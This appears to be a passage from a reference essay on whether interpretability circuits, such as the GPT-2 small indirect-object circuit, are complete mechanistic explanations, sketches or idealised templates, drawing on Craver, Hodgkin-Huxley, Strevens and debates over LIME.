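# Mechanistic explanation in neural networks: idealised templates or complete accounts

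## What are mechanisms and circuits?

Neural networks learn from data, so nobody writes down the procedure they use to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out that procedure by looking inside the trained network. A typical result is a circuit, which is a diagram of the part of the network that researchers propose carries out one task. The diagram may have a few dozen components with arrows between them, while the whole network may have billions of adjustable numbers.

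People disagree about whether a circuit diagram is a complete explanation of the behaviour, an unfinished part of one, or an idealised template. An idealised template is a simplified and partly false description that fits many cases approximately and may still explain the behaviour. The answer depends on what a mechanistic explanation has to contain, which philosophers of science were debating well before anyone drew a circuit for a language model.

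### Mechanisms

Most people start from the definition in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which describes mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. *Explanation* (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2005) similarly defines a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" through its parts, their operations and the way they fit together. Its example is the heart. The four chambers contract and relax, and the four valves stop blood from flowing backwards. The heart pumps only because these parts are in the right places and work at the right times.

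Many more definitions followed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal one that philosophers have widely adopted, in which a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce a phenomenon. The phenomenon is whatever behaviour one wants to explain, and it determines what belongs to the mechanism. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Someone explaining the sound would focus on the valves snapping shut and could skip most of what matters for pumping. Likewise, nobody can identify "the circuit" in a network without first specifying which behaviour it is a circuit for.

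Accounts of mechanisms differ on how much a description must include. Machamer and colleagues set a demanding standard, on which a complete description has no gaps from start to finish. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can say what that activity is. *Mechanisms in Science* is less strict and allows explanations to be more or less complete for different practical purposes. Much of the argument about circuits repeats this disagreement.

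Bechtel and Abrahamsen also distinguish a mechanism from an explanation of it. Hearts pumped blood long before anyone understood them, so the mechanism in nature does not explain anything by itself. People explain it using models, and a model can be wrong without affecting the mechanism.

We can explain how a heart pumps by describing its chambers and valves, or explain how an embryo comes to have a heart by describing its development. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation constitutive and the second etiological. An etiological explanation of a neural network describes its training, which includes the data and the process that adjusted the network to fit them. Circuits are constitutive explanations, so a perfect circuit for some behaviour could leave the behaviour's origin in training entirely unexplained. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that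 interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and that there is still plenty of room for work on how and why those mechanisms form.

### Inside a transformer

Most recent circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Its weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular prompt, so they change when the prompt does.

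At each token position the network keeps a long list of activations called the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the text. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in:

new stream = old stream + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

Attention heads move information between positions. For a given position, a head calculates how strongly to draw on each position up to that point, then brings over a transformed copy of the information there. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer comes after the heads and applies a nonlinear function to the stream at one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes MLP layers as often transforming features and retrieving facts.

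Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the original encoding and one term for each component. This makes transformers unusually easy to decompose mathematically. However, what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones added, and the sum alone doesn't show those dependencies.

At the last position, the network converts the final stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

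A single neuron, one entry in the inner list of an MLP layer, often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers describe what activations represent in terms of features instead. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that predicts the presence of some concept and has a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word is used more loosely, sometimes for the internal thing, such as a direction, and sometimes for what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. Knowing that a model represents the bridge doesn't tell anyone which vehicle it uses, and finding one vehicle doesn't rule out others. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal.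 Researchers found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show that the direction is all there is to how the model represents refusal.

### The two-names task

Much of the literature uses the example prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", and the task is to identify the indirect object. A person could do this by listing the names, striking out the one that occurs twice, and giving the one that is left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, handles prompts like this. They built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

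The task is still in use. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and partly to allow comparison with earlier circuit work.

The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". When one converts logits to probabilities, both names get the same divisor, and it cancels:

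logit(Mary) − logit(John) = ln [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

A difference of zero means the model gives both names the same probability, and a positive difference means it gives "Mary" a higher one. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. In a prompt with a difference of 3.56, "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

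The average probability of the right name was only 49%, though. Much of the rest goes to other continuations ("the" would also be grammatical), which is a good reason to prefer the logit difference. Much of what the network does presumably raises the logits of both names together, for example whatever represents that a drink usually goes to a person. The subtraction removes these shared effects and leaves the preference for Mary over John.

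So the choice of measure defines the phenomenon narrowly. An account of the logit difference doesn't explain why the model produces a name at all. Scoring can also change the reported accuracy. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at about 80%, far below 99.3%. One would expect a lower figure if a prompt counts as solved only when "Mary" outscores every other token in the vocabulary, though differences between the prompts might also contribute.

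### Circuits

To identify a circuit in a network, researchers first draw the network's computation as a graph, as Millière and Buckner (2024) describe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. The nodes are components at a chosen level of detail, such as attention heads or single neurons, and the arrows show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subgraph (some of the nodes and arrows) that carries out a particular behaviour. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the two-names task has 26 attention heads.

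Every component of a transformer adds to a stream that all later layers use, so almost any component could affect almost any later one. A circuit is therefore largely a claim about which parts of this dense graph one can ignore. Researchers test such claims by intervening, for instance by removing a component's contribution (ablation) or copying in its value from a run on another prompt (activation patching).

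Researchers choose which units a circuit is made of. Wang and colleagues used whole attention heads, where earlier work on image networks had used features. Researchers also choose how much behaviour the circuit should explain. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that looks for components sufficient for a capability across a whole dataset from research that traces how features combine to give the output on one prompt. A circuit could be complete for a single prompt and badly incomplete for the task, or complete for the task while covering a small part of the model, so calling a circuit "complete" means little without specifying whether it is complete for the prompt, the task or the whole model.

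Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that the philosophers' notion of a mechanism, developed for hearts and synapses, also applies to neural networks, and that interpretability researchers already follow the method philosophers drew from biology. They break a system down into parts and operations (decomposition), work out which part performs which operation (localisation), and sometimes reassemble the parts into a working model (recomposition).

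His best case is an OpenAI study of curve detectors, groups of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The researchers traced how simple edge filters in the early layers combine into lines and then into curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow that account, and the hand-made detectors behaved much like the trained ones. This is strong evidence, since a badly wrong account of the wiring would probably not have produced working curve detectors. It shows that the described procedure is enough to detect curves, but not whether the original network also does something the account misses.

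Rabiza's other case is Anthropic's work on a small language model, in which researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater, who did not know which were features and which were neurons, found the features much easier to interpret. This decomposition provides a long list of parts but much less information about how they work together.

A strict mechanist can object that a neural network is a piece of mathematics, not a mechanism. A computer usually runs it as matrix multiplications, with no physical neurons, so on this view a full mechanistic explanation would have to describe the machine. Rabiza replies that networks are functional mechanisms, whose parts have roles that many kinds of hardware could fill, but he grants that an explanation at this level is only a sketch. This concession matters little for circuits, because the same weights produce the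 same logits on a different chip, apart from rounding. The omissions that people worry about are heads, MLP layers and features, which are all part of the mathematics.

### What "mechanistic" means

Researchers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found that researchers applied the label to research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, any study of a network's internals, the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety, and interpretability research in general.

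Only the causal sense is relevant to explanation. It requires a claim about causes that lie between input and output. Testing a model on many prompts doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does finding that an activation correlates with a word.

Some researchers also require a complete causal path from the model's input to its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate how demanding this is with induction heads, attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", an induction head attends to the "B" that followed an earlier "A", and the model predicts "B". This is an adequate account of one component, but an account of the full path would also have to explain how the model recognises that the input repeats and how attending to "B" leads to predicting "B". This requirement applies the no-gaps standard of Machamer and colleagues to neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe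 report that few researchers had adopted it by 2024, and it would exclude most of the field's early work.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a definition with four conditions:

- The explanation is model-level: it concerns the network itself and not the software product around it.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things really there in the network.
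- It is causal-mechanistic, going step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so that evidence could count against it.

The ontic condition is a problem for idealised templates. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast ontic explanations with ones that may rely on idealisations matching nothing real, and read literally, this condition excludes any partly false description. They also hold that the right level of precision depends on what the explanation is for. These two positions are compatible if lower precision only means leaving things out, but they are harder to reconcile if the simplified description is partly false.

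Researchers disagree more deeply about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a trained network contains a unique explanation of itself, which researchers try to extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, much as biologists describe organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. The comparison supports using descriptions at different levels, but gives less support for accepting two incompatible descriptions at the same level. The field has not agreed on a unit either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) lists neurons, learned features, circuits and trajectories of activity over time as things that different methods treat as the mechanism, and raises the question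 of what any given result establishes about one.

### Full access without understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers who have a network's weights can read every one of them, observe every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value at any point. Neuroscientists can record only a small share of the cells in a living brain, and no two of their trials are quite alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the network researcher to a physicist who knows all the fundamental particles and forces and can move each atom at will. Even with all this data, researchers still don't understand how the networks work.

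Millière and Buckner note that one could, in principle, write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function. The description would be complete, but they think it would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular case.

A list of every multiplication from the prompt to the logit of "Mary" passes a literal reading of the no-gaps test, because each step leads to the next. But it gives the numbers that decide between Mary and John the same standing as the millions that don't, and no human could follow it. Any explanation that a person can use leaves things out, so this is not a fault peculiar to circuits. The dispute is over how much a circuit may leave out, and whether what it keeps has to be true.

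## Is a circuit a sketch, a possible mechanism or an idealisation?

A circuit diagram can be incomplete or wrong, and these are separate problems, although people often confuse them. A diagram with gaps may be correct in what it does show, while one without gaps may describe a procedure that the network never uses. The philosopher Carl Craver distinguished the two problems in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006).

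### Two scales

One of Craver's scales measures how much of a mechanism a description covers. A mechanism sketch, at the bottom, describes some parts and activities but has gaps. An ideally complete description, at the top, includes everything relevant to every aspect of the phenomenon. Mechanism schemata fall in between and leave out the details of particular cases to varying degrees. Craver puts purely phenomenal models at the sketch end, because they reproduce a system's inputs and outputs without describing its insides. He thinks that few if any models are ideally complete, and that one that was would be too unwieldy to use.

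The other scale measures how well a description matches the actual mechanism. It runs from how-possibly models, which are conjectures about parts that could produce the phenomenon, to how-actually models, which describe the parts and activities that do produce it. How-plausibly models lie between them and are more or less consistent with what people know about the parts.

A description of a mechanism can be detailed without being accurate about the system it is meant to explain, or accurate with little detail. A slide rule can be used to multiply numbers because sliding one logarithmic scale along another adds logarithms, and log a + log b = log ab. Even a complete description of this device wouldn't explain how most people multiply. By contrast, "the heart moves blood by contracting" is true but leaves out most of the detail.

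The same goes for the two-names task. A complete program that strikes out the repeated name would answer "Mary" every time, but it would still be a how-possibly model of GPT-2 small until someone found the parts of the network that carry out each step. An experimenter who removes one attention head and sees the preference for "Mary" collapse has found a real part, but has only a very thin sketch of the mechanism. Adding heads to the diagram makes it less sketchy, but only experiments on the network can show whether it is true.

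Craver wants explanations to describe a mechanism's real parts because people who know the mechanism can say what would happen under conditions they have never observed. He cites experiments in which Daniel Povinelli put a peanut in a clear tube with a small trap in the bottom. Three of seven chimpanzees learned to push the peanut out without losing it, apparently by following the rule of inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They kept following the rule when Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless. A rule like "GPT-2 gives the name that occurs once" has the same limitation. It predicts the model's answers well on ordinary prompts, but it can't be used to predict what would happen if someone removed an attention head.

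### The Hodgkin-Huxley model

Craver's main case is the model of the nerve impulse that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, which won them a Nobel Prize. A nerve cell at rest has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. In an impulse, or action potential, the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and falls back. Hodgkin and Huxley wrote the total current across the membrane as a sum of four terms:

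I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak of other ions. For potassium and sodium, the current is a maximum conductance G, times the fraction of it available at that moment (n⁴ or m³h), times the difference between the voltage and the level at which that ion stops flowing. Hodgkin and Huxley could derive the shape, speed and threshold of the impulse, and several other features, from this equation.

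Only the variables n, m and h describe how the membrane opens and closes, and Hodgkin and Huxley chose them to fit their curves. They could have used a single variable for sodium, but found two easier to fit. They did have a physical picture in mind, in which sodium gets through only when three activating particles have each moved into place and no inactivating particle blocks the way. If each activating particle is in place with probability m, the way is clear with probability h, and these events are independent, then the chance that sodium can pass is m³h. With m = 0.5 and h = 0.6, that is 7.5%. But other equations would have fitted equally well and suggested different particles, or none. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had imagined.

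Craver concludes that the equations alone describe the action potential without explaining it. In his view, the equations and what physiologists already knew about ions and membranes amounted to a sketch, and the particles were at most a how-possibly model. The word "channel" was also a placeholder for years. Between 1965 and 1973, senior scientists at the Biophysical Society's annual meetings would ask anyone who used it to first declare that it had no mechanistic implications. Biochemists later isolated the channels, which are proteins that change shape, and learned much about how they open and close. Craver holds that only these discoveries explained the action potential.

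Craver argues that an equation doesn't distinguish causes from effects, in reply to the objection that the equations already show what depends on what, such as conductance on voltage. For example, a pendulum's period can be calculated from its length, and its length from its period, but only the length is a cause.

A circuit that closely reproduces a network's logit difference has passed the same kind of test as Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations, and a quite different circuit might pass it too. Circuit researchers have an advantage over Hodgkin and Huxley, because the nodes in a circuit diagram are real attention heads whose weights anyone can inspect. The description of what each head does is the part most likely to correspond to nothing in the network.

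### Filler terms

Craver warns about filler terms, which name an activity without giving any detail of it. His examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". These terms are harmless when people acknowledge that they are placeholders, or can replace them with something they already understand, as biologists can with "coding" in DNA. They do damage when people forget that a word like "encode" stands for a process they know nothing about.

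Labels for attention heads can be filler terms. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads in their two-names circuit into classes named by role. Name mover heads copy a name to the end of the prompt, and S-inhibition heads stop them from copying the subject, "John". Craver lists "inhibit" as a filler term. If we know only that removing a head makes the model more likely to answer "John", then saying "this head inhibits the subject" just restates the experiment's result as if it were an activity.

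To replace the word "inhibit", one has to give the steps it stands for. At the last position in the prompt, an S-inhibition head attends to the second "John" and adds a vector to the residual stream. Name mover heads in later layers use that stream to compute how strongly to attend to each earlier position. The added vector lowers their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit. Once these steps are given, "inhibit" is shorthand for a process that researchers can check, and Wang and colleagues checked much of it.

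The vector could carry the name itself, in which case the name movers will avoid "John" wherever it occurs, or it could carry a position, in which case they will avoid that place in the sentence whoever's name is there. Calling it "a signal about the subject" would be filler until someone found out which. Wang and colleagues found evidence of both, with position having the larger effect. Their circuit contains no MLP layers, though, so whatever those layers contribute is still a gap in the explanation.

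"Encode" is harder to replace. The network computes every activation after the second "John" partly from that word, so many of them will carry some information about it. But on the account Williams and colleagues describe, a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and thereby drive behaviour. So a researcher who says a head encodes the repeated name should be able to point to a later component that uses the information. Even then, philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things.

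### Mapping models to mechanisms

Kaplan and Craver, in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), drew a general requirement from the Hodgkin-Huxley case. A mathematical model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities or features of their organisation, and the dependencies between variables plausibly correspond to causal relations. In the 1952 equations, the voltage V meets this requirement, but n, m and h do not.

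The heads in a circuit diagram meet this requirement trivially, because researchers took them from the network in the first place. The arrows need evidence, since each one is a claim that one head affects another by a particular route. The requirement is hardest to meet for the algorithm that people read into the diagram. "Find the repeated name, rule it out, give the other one" contains a variable, the repeated name, whose value in the example prompt is "John". If the network runs this algorithm, some internal state should correspond to that variable, and changing its value to "Mary" should make the model answer "John". Causal abstraction, a formal theory of such correspondences, makes this test precise.

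Suzuki and Sugawara, in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), apply a version of the requirement to the question of whether language models explain human language. They require a model to take the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and correspond structurally to human neural mechanisms at a suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that current models fall short but are still useful as how-possibly explanations. For example, a model that learns a grammatical pattern without a particular innate constraint is evidence against the claim that learners need it. Similarly, a circuit that turned out not to be the one GPT-2 uses might still show that a few attention heads are enough for the task.

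Some philosophers deny that a model must map onto parts to explain something. Chirimuuta, in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014), discusses the Gabor model, a formula for how cells in the visual cortex respond to patterns of light. One can use it to work out how the response would differ for a different pattern, though it doesn't describe the wiring that produces the response. Ross, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2014), analyses another mathematical model that she thinks explains without fitting the mechanist framework. A mechanist can reply that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations could also be used to answer many what-if questions, yet Hodgkin and Huxley did not think they had an explanation. The two sides agree about what the formulas can do but not about whether to call it explaining. Even if Chirimuuta and Ross are right, their argument does little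 to support a circuit as an explanation, because its proponents put it forward as an account of parts and what they do.

### Abstraction and idealisation

Craver requires an explanatory description to be true, or true enough. Much of science relies on descriptions that scientists know to be false, so it matters what counts as "true enough".

Abstraction leaves out details without saying anything false, while idealisation describes a system in a way known to be false in some respect. Sullivan's *SIDEs* (2024), a paper on explanations of AI, illustrates idealisation with London's Tube map. The map abstracts by leaving out a great deal, and it also idealises by drawing winding tunnels as straight lines.

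Circuit researchers both omit parts of a network and idealise it. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so a diagram of 26 of them omits 118. The diagram may still be true as a list of the heads that matter to the two-names task. But researchers often test a circuit by fixing the output of everything outside it at an average value, and they treat the network's resulting output as the circuit's behaviour. In effect, they describe the network as if the outputs of the other 118 heads didn't depend on the details of the prompt. The researchers know this is false, so the description is an idealisation.

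Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), sorted idealisations by what their users want from them. Rohwer and Rice, in *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (2013), summarise his three kinds:

- Galilean idealisation makes a problem tractable. Galileo wanted to study falling without air resistance and, having no vacuum, used the least resistance he could get. The ultimate aim is full accuracy, so the justification lapses once better tools arrive.
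- Minimalist idealisation keeps only the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. Its users do not plan to remove it, because it helps them to explain.
- Multiple-models idealisation uses several incompatible models at once. The US National Weather Service, for example, combines three because this gives the best forecasts.

If circuits are Galilean idealisations, researchers leave heads out because they can't yet handle all of them, and a circuit is in practice a sketch that somebody should finish. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the philosopher Ernan McMullin's similar view that a model with Galilean idealisations gives a full explanation only if scientists could in principle correct them. The multiple-models reading would allow several conflicting circuits for one behaviour. The weather forecasts are weak support for this, since their purpose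 is prediction. Anyone who wants a simplified circuit to count as an explanation as it stands will probably need the minimalist reading.

Michael Strevens gave the best-known version of it in his 2008 book *Depth*. On his account, an idealised model has a true part, which contains the difference-makers, and an openly false part, which flags what makes no difference. The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact. Physicists can put the interactions back in by adding terms:

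PV/nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

Here n/V is the density of the gas, and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. In a warm gas at low density, the corrections are tiny. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the first is about 0.02%. The corrections are not actually zero, but treating them as zero conveys that interactions hardly affect the pressure, which the longer equation would obscure. At high pressure interactions do matter, and physicists use other laws. Fixing 118 heads at their averages would likewise signal that their variation makes no difference to the circuit's choice between the names.

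*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that many idealised models distort their targets as a whole, including the features that make a difference, and so rejects this division into a true part and a harmless false part. The objection has some force for transformers, because giving a head outside the circuit a false output also changes the input that later heads inside the circuit receive from the residual stream.

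Robert Batterman and Collin Rice proposed a different defence in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a toy fluid made of point particles that hop around a hexagonal grid. It reproduces the way real fluids flow through a pipe, although no real fluid is anything like it. They think the explanation lies in a further demonstration that a very wide class of systems, including both water and the toy, flows in the same way whatever the small-scale details, rather than in a few important causes that the toy shares with water. Ross uses this account for her neuroscience example. For circuits, it would require showing why networks with very different weights end up behaving alike, which a single circuit from a single network can't do, however well it performs.

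Rohwer and Rice add a fourth kind of idealisation, with an example from evolutionary biology. Animals competing for a resource often hold back from fighting to the death, and biologists once thought that only selection between groups could explain this. In the Hawk-Dove game, a resource is worth V and an injury costs C, where C is larger than V. Two hawks fight, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes V, and the dove gets nothing. Two doves get V/2 each. If a fraction p of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

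hawk: p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V

dove: (1 − p)V/2

In the hawk-dove model, the two strategies do equally well when the proportion of hawks is V/C, where V is the value of the contested resource and C is the harm from an injury. If V is 2 and C is 10, the population settles at 20% hawks, so selection on individuals can maintain restraint in fighting. The model assumes an infinite, asexual population, and nobody offers it as the history of any real species. Rohwer and Rice call it explanatory but don't call it an explanation. A toy transformer built by hand to solve the two-names task would likewise be both an idealisation and a how-possibly model. So showing that a simplified circuit is useful doesn't settle whether it describes the actual mechanism.

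### Fleisher and Sullivan on explanations of AI

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher extended the defence of idealisation to methods for explaining AI, such as LIME, which explains a single decision by a classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records how the classifier labels each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula shows which features of the input mattered most. In one case LIME revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

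Critics had called LIME's explanations rationalisations, because the network doesn't compute a linear formula and the formula doesn't always match the network's decisions. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that they discredit the explanations. The ideal gas law also misdescribes how gases work and gets some pressures wrong, yet it helps people understand gases. He argues that LIME's falsehoods aid understanding too, because they make the explanation simple enough to follow, mark irrelevant features by giving them no weight, and focus the explanation on the causal pattern that the user cares about.

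Sullivan agrees that falsehood is not an objection in itself, but she objects that Fleisher shows what these methods aim for without testing whether they achieve it. She gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modellers limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, but allowed nitrogen from farms to travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later dropped the limit.

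For an idealised explanation to succeed, Sullivan requires that it suit its purpose, that the way of idealising have a justification, that it pass a suitable test, and that its audience understand its limits. She takes minimalist idealisation as her working hypothesis and sets out three possible tests. Write b for the AI system and e for the simplified model of it:

- Map: e(x) = b(x) for every input x.
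- Elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X), where X is the full set of features and Y is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant.
- Prob: another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above some threshold t.

Feature-importance methods perform poorly. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method matched the original system only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers built classifiers for which LIME and a similar method, SHAP, failed to reveal the most important feature, which suggests that these methods don't reliably satisfy elimination either. Fleisher also concedes that good explanations of this kind may be rare now, so he and Sullivan differ little in practice.

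Circuits allow a more direct test. Sullivan knew of no experiment on feature-importance methods that captured elimination, but circuit researchers routinely test something like it on components by ablating everything outside a circuit and checking that the behaviour survives. The usual experiment is weaker than her rule because elimination covers every set of omitted parts, and 118 heads have about 3 × 10³⁵ subsets, while the experiment removes all of them together. Suppose one omitted head raises the logit difference by 1 and another lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged, so the experiment doesn't detect their effects, but removing either one changes the odds between the names by a factor of about 2.7.

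Räz, in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024), thinks that departures from the truth threaten the objectivity of explanations, but that nobody can avoid them entirely. If he is right, it is more useful to test whether particular falsehoods do harm than to ban them all, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ontic condition would if read literally.

### Do researchers pass off sketches as explanations?

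Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), think that much interpretability research stops well short of describing a mechanism. They say many studies treat locating a component that affects a behaviour as a complete mechanistic explanation. Researchers may find a neuron without saying what it does, or map a circuit without breaking it down into steps. Following Craver, Vilas and colleagues warn that such gaps can create a false sense of understanding.

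Vilas and colleagues give the example of factual recall. Researchers had identified MLP layers in the middle of a GPT model as carrying factual information, but a later study found that intervening there did not edit the facts as expected. Vilas and colleagues raise the possibility that people had misjudged what these layers do because nobody had worked out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. This is plausible, but the location could also have been right and the editing method poor.

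Vilas and colleagues don't count how many studies have the fault, so their "a great number" rests on a few citations. Saphra and Wiegreffe's report that few researchers required a full causal path by 2024 lends the claim some support. Vilas and colleagues also name exceptions, including Wang and colleagues' two-names circuit. That circuit breaks the behaviour into steps, as the S-inhibition heads illustrate, but it includes no MLP layers, so it would fail a strict no-gaps test even though these critics praise it.

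However, leaving gaps in an explanation is a different fault from hiding them, and Craver doesn't object to a black box that everyone recognises as one. The charge applies strongly to researchers who find a location and call it a mechanism, but only weakly to those who publish a partial circuit as partial. It doesn't apply at all where the missing details are irrelevant. Vilas and colleagues themselves accept that an explanation can be complete at one level of abstraction while ignoring details at others.

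Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in processing speech, but they understood what the parts did much better after working out what computational steps the task might need. Vilas and colleagues recommend studying neural networks the same way, by describing what the system does and why, proposing an algorithm, and then matching its steps to components. This should expose filler terms, because a label like "inhibition" has to correspond to a definite step.

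### Three working criteria

A sketch and an idealised template can look identical on the page, since both are diagrams with most of the network missing. None of these philosophers offers a ready-made test for telling them apart in the case of circuits. The following three criteria are this reference's own. A circuit is an idealised template, and not a sketch, if:

1. What it omits makes no difference to the contrast it explains.
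2. It fits many cases.
3. People can name its falsehoods and put a bound on their size.

The first criterion applies Strevens's idea to a specific contrast. Suppose an omitted head adds 2 to the logits of both "Mary" and "John". Its contribution cancels in the logit difference, so the head is irrelevant to why the model prefers "Mary" to "John". But if the head leaves the logit of "the" unchanged, it multiplies the probability of "Mary" relative to "the" by about 7.4. The same diagram could then be a template for explaining why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but a sketch for explaining why it prefers "Mary" to "the".

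The second criterion is what makes an account a template. The ideal gas law covers many gases, whereas an account of one prompt in one network could be true and still apply to nothing else. A template will fit its cases only approximately. One way to state the fit, based on Sullivan's prob rule, is that the circuit gives the same answer as the network on at least, say, 95% of prompts of a certain kind. Experiments are needed to find out whether real circuits recur in this way across prompts and models.

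The gas law also illustrates the third criterion. Its main false assumption is that molecules don't interact, and the correction terms show how much that matters. Philosophers call checking or removing such assumptions de-idealisation. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard philosophical account of de-idealisation is itself too idealised, and that physicists check their idealisations in at least three ways: within a model, between models, and through measurement. Interpretability researchers are better placed than most physicists to make such checks, because they can compare a circuit directly with the full network, for example by putting omitted heads back one at a time.

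A useful bound on a circuit's error has to hold for individual prompts, or come with a statement of how often it fails. If the error is never more than 0.5, then on a prompt with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, the circuit's odds will be between about 21 and 58 to 1, still strongly in favour of "Mary". On a prompt where the network's own difference is only 0.3, an error of the same size could reverse the answer. An average error can also be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

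Craver's question about what is actually there still applies alongside these criteria. A circuit could omit only irrelevant heads and still come with a false account of the heads it keeps, which would make it a how-possibly model. Until someone measures what the omitted parts do, we can't know whether the circuit meets the first criterion, and calling it an idealisation would obscure a gap in the explanation.

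## Which details of a mechanism are relevant to an explanation?

If filling the gaps in a sketch makes it a better explanation, then every further detail should improve it more. Critics of the mechanists reject their view for this reason, because scientists leave out most of what they know about a mechanism and often explain it better as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of smoking and lung cancer. Any single carcinogen in the smoke accounts for only some of the cases, while smoking accounts for most of them, so the more detailed explanation covers fewer cases. If more detail were always better, the best explanation of why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" would be a list of every multiplication the network performs.

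Craver denies that he ever endorsed such a rule. In correspondence cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he points out that he had already called an ideally complete description unwieldy. In a lengthy 2020 reply, he and Kaplan argue that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that which details are relevant depends on the contrast being explained, such as why a nerve impulse peaks at one voltage rather than a higher one.

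The reply needs an account of relevance, and "makes some difference" is too loose a criterion. Mechanists prefer to explain a gas's behaviour by its moving molecules rather than by a bare law relating pressure to temperature. But they don't usually ask for the exact forces between the molecules, although changing those forces would change the gas's behaviour slightly. The problem is worse in transformers. Nearly every component shifts the logit of "Mary" a little, so this criterion would count as relevant everything that Craver and Kaplan wanted to exclude.

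### Contrastive questions

A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people normally explain it by the spark. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks why only some causes explain an effect. The contrastive answer is that someone who asks why a barn burned down usually wants to know why it burned when other barns didn't. The other barns had oxygen too, so oxygen doesn't explain the difference.

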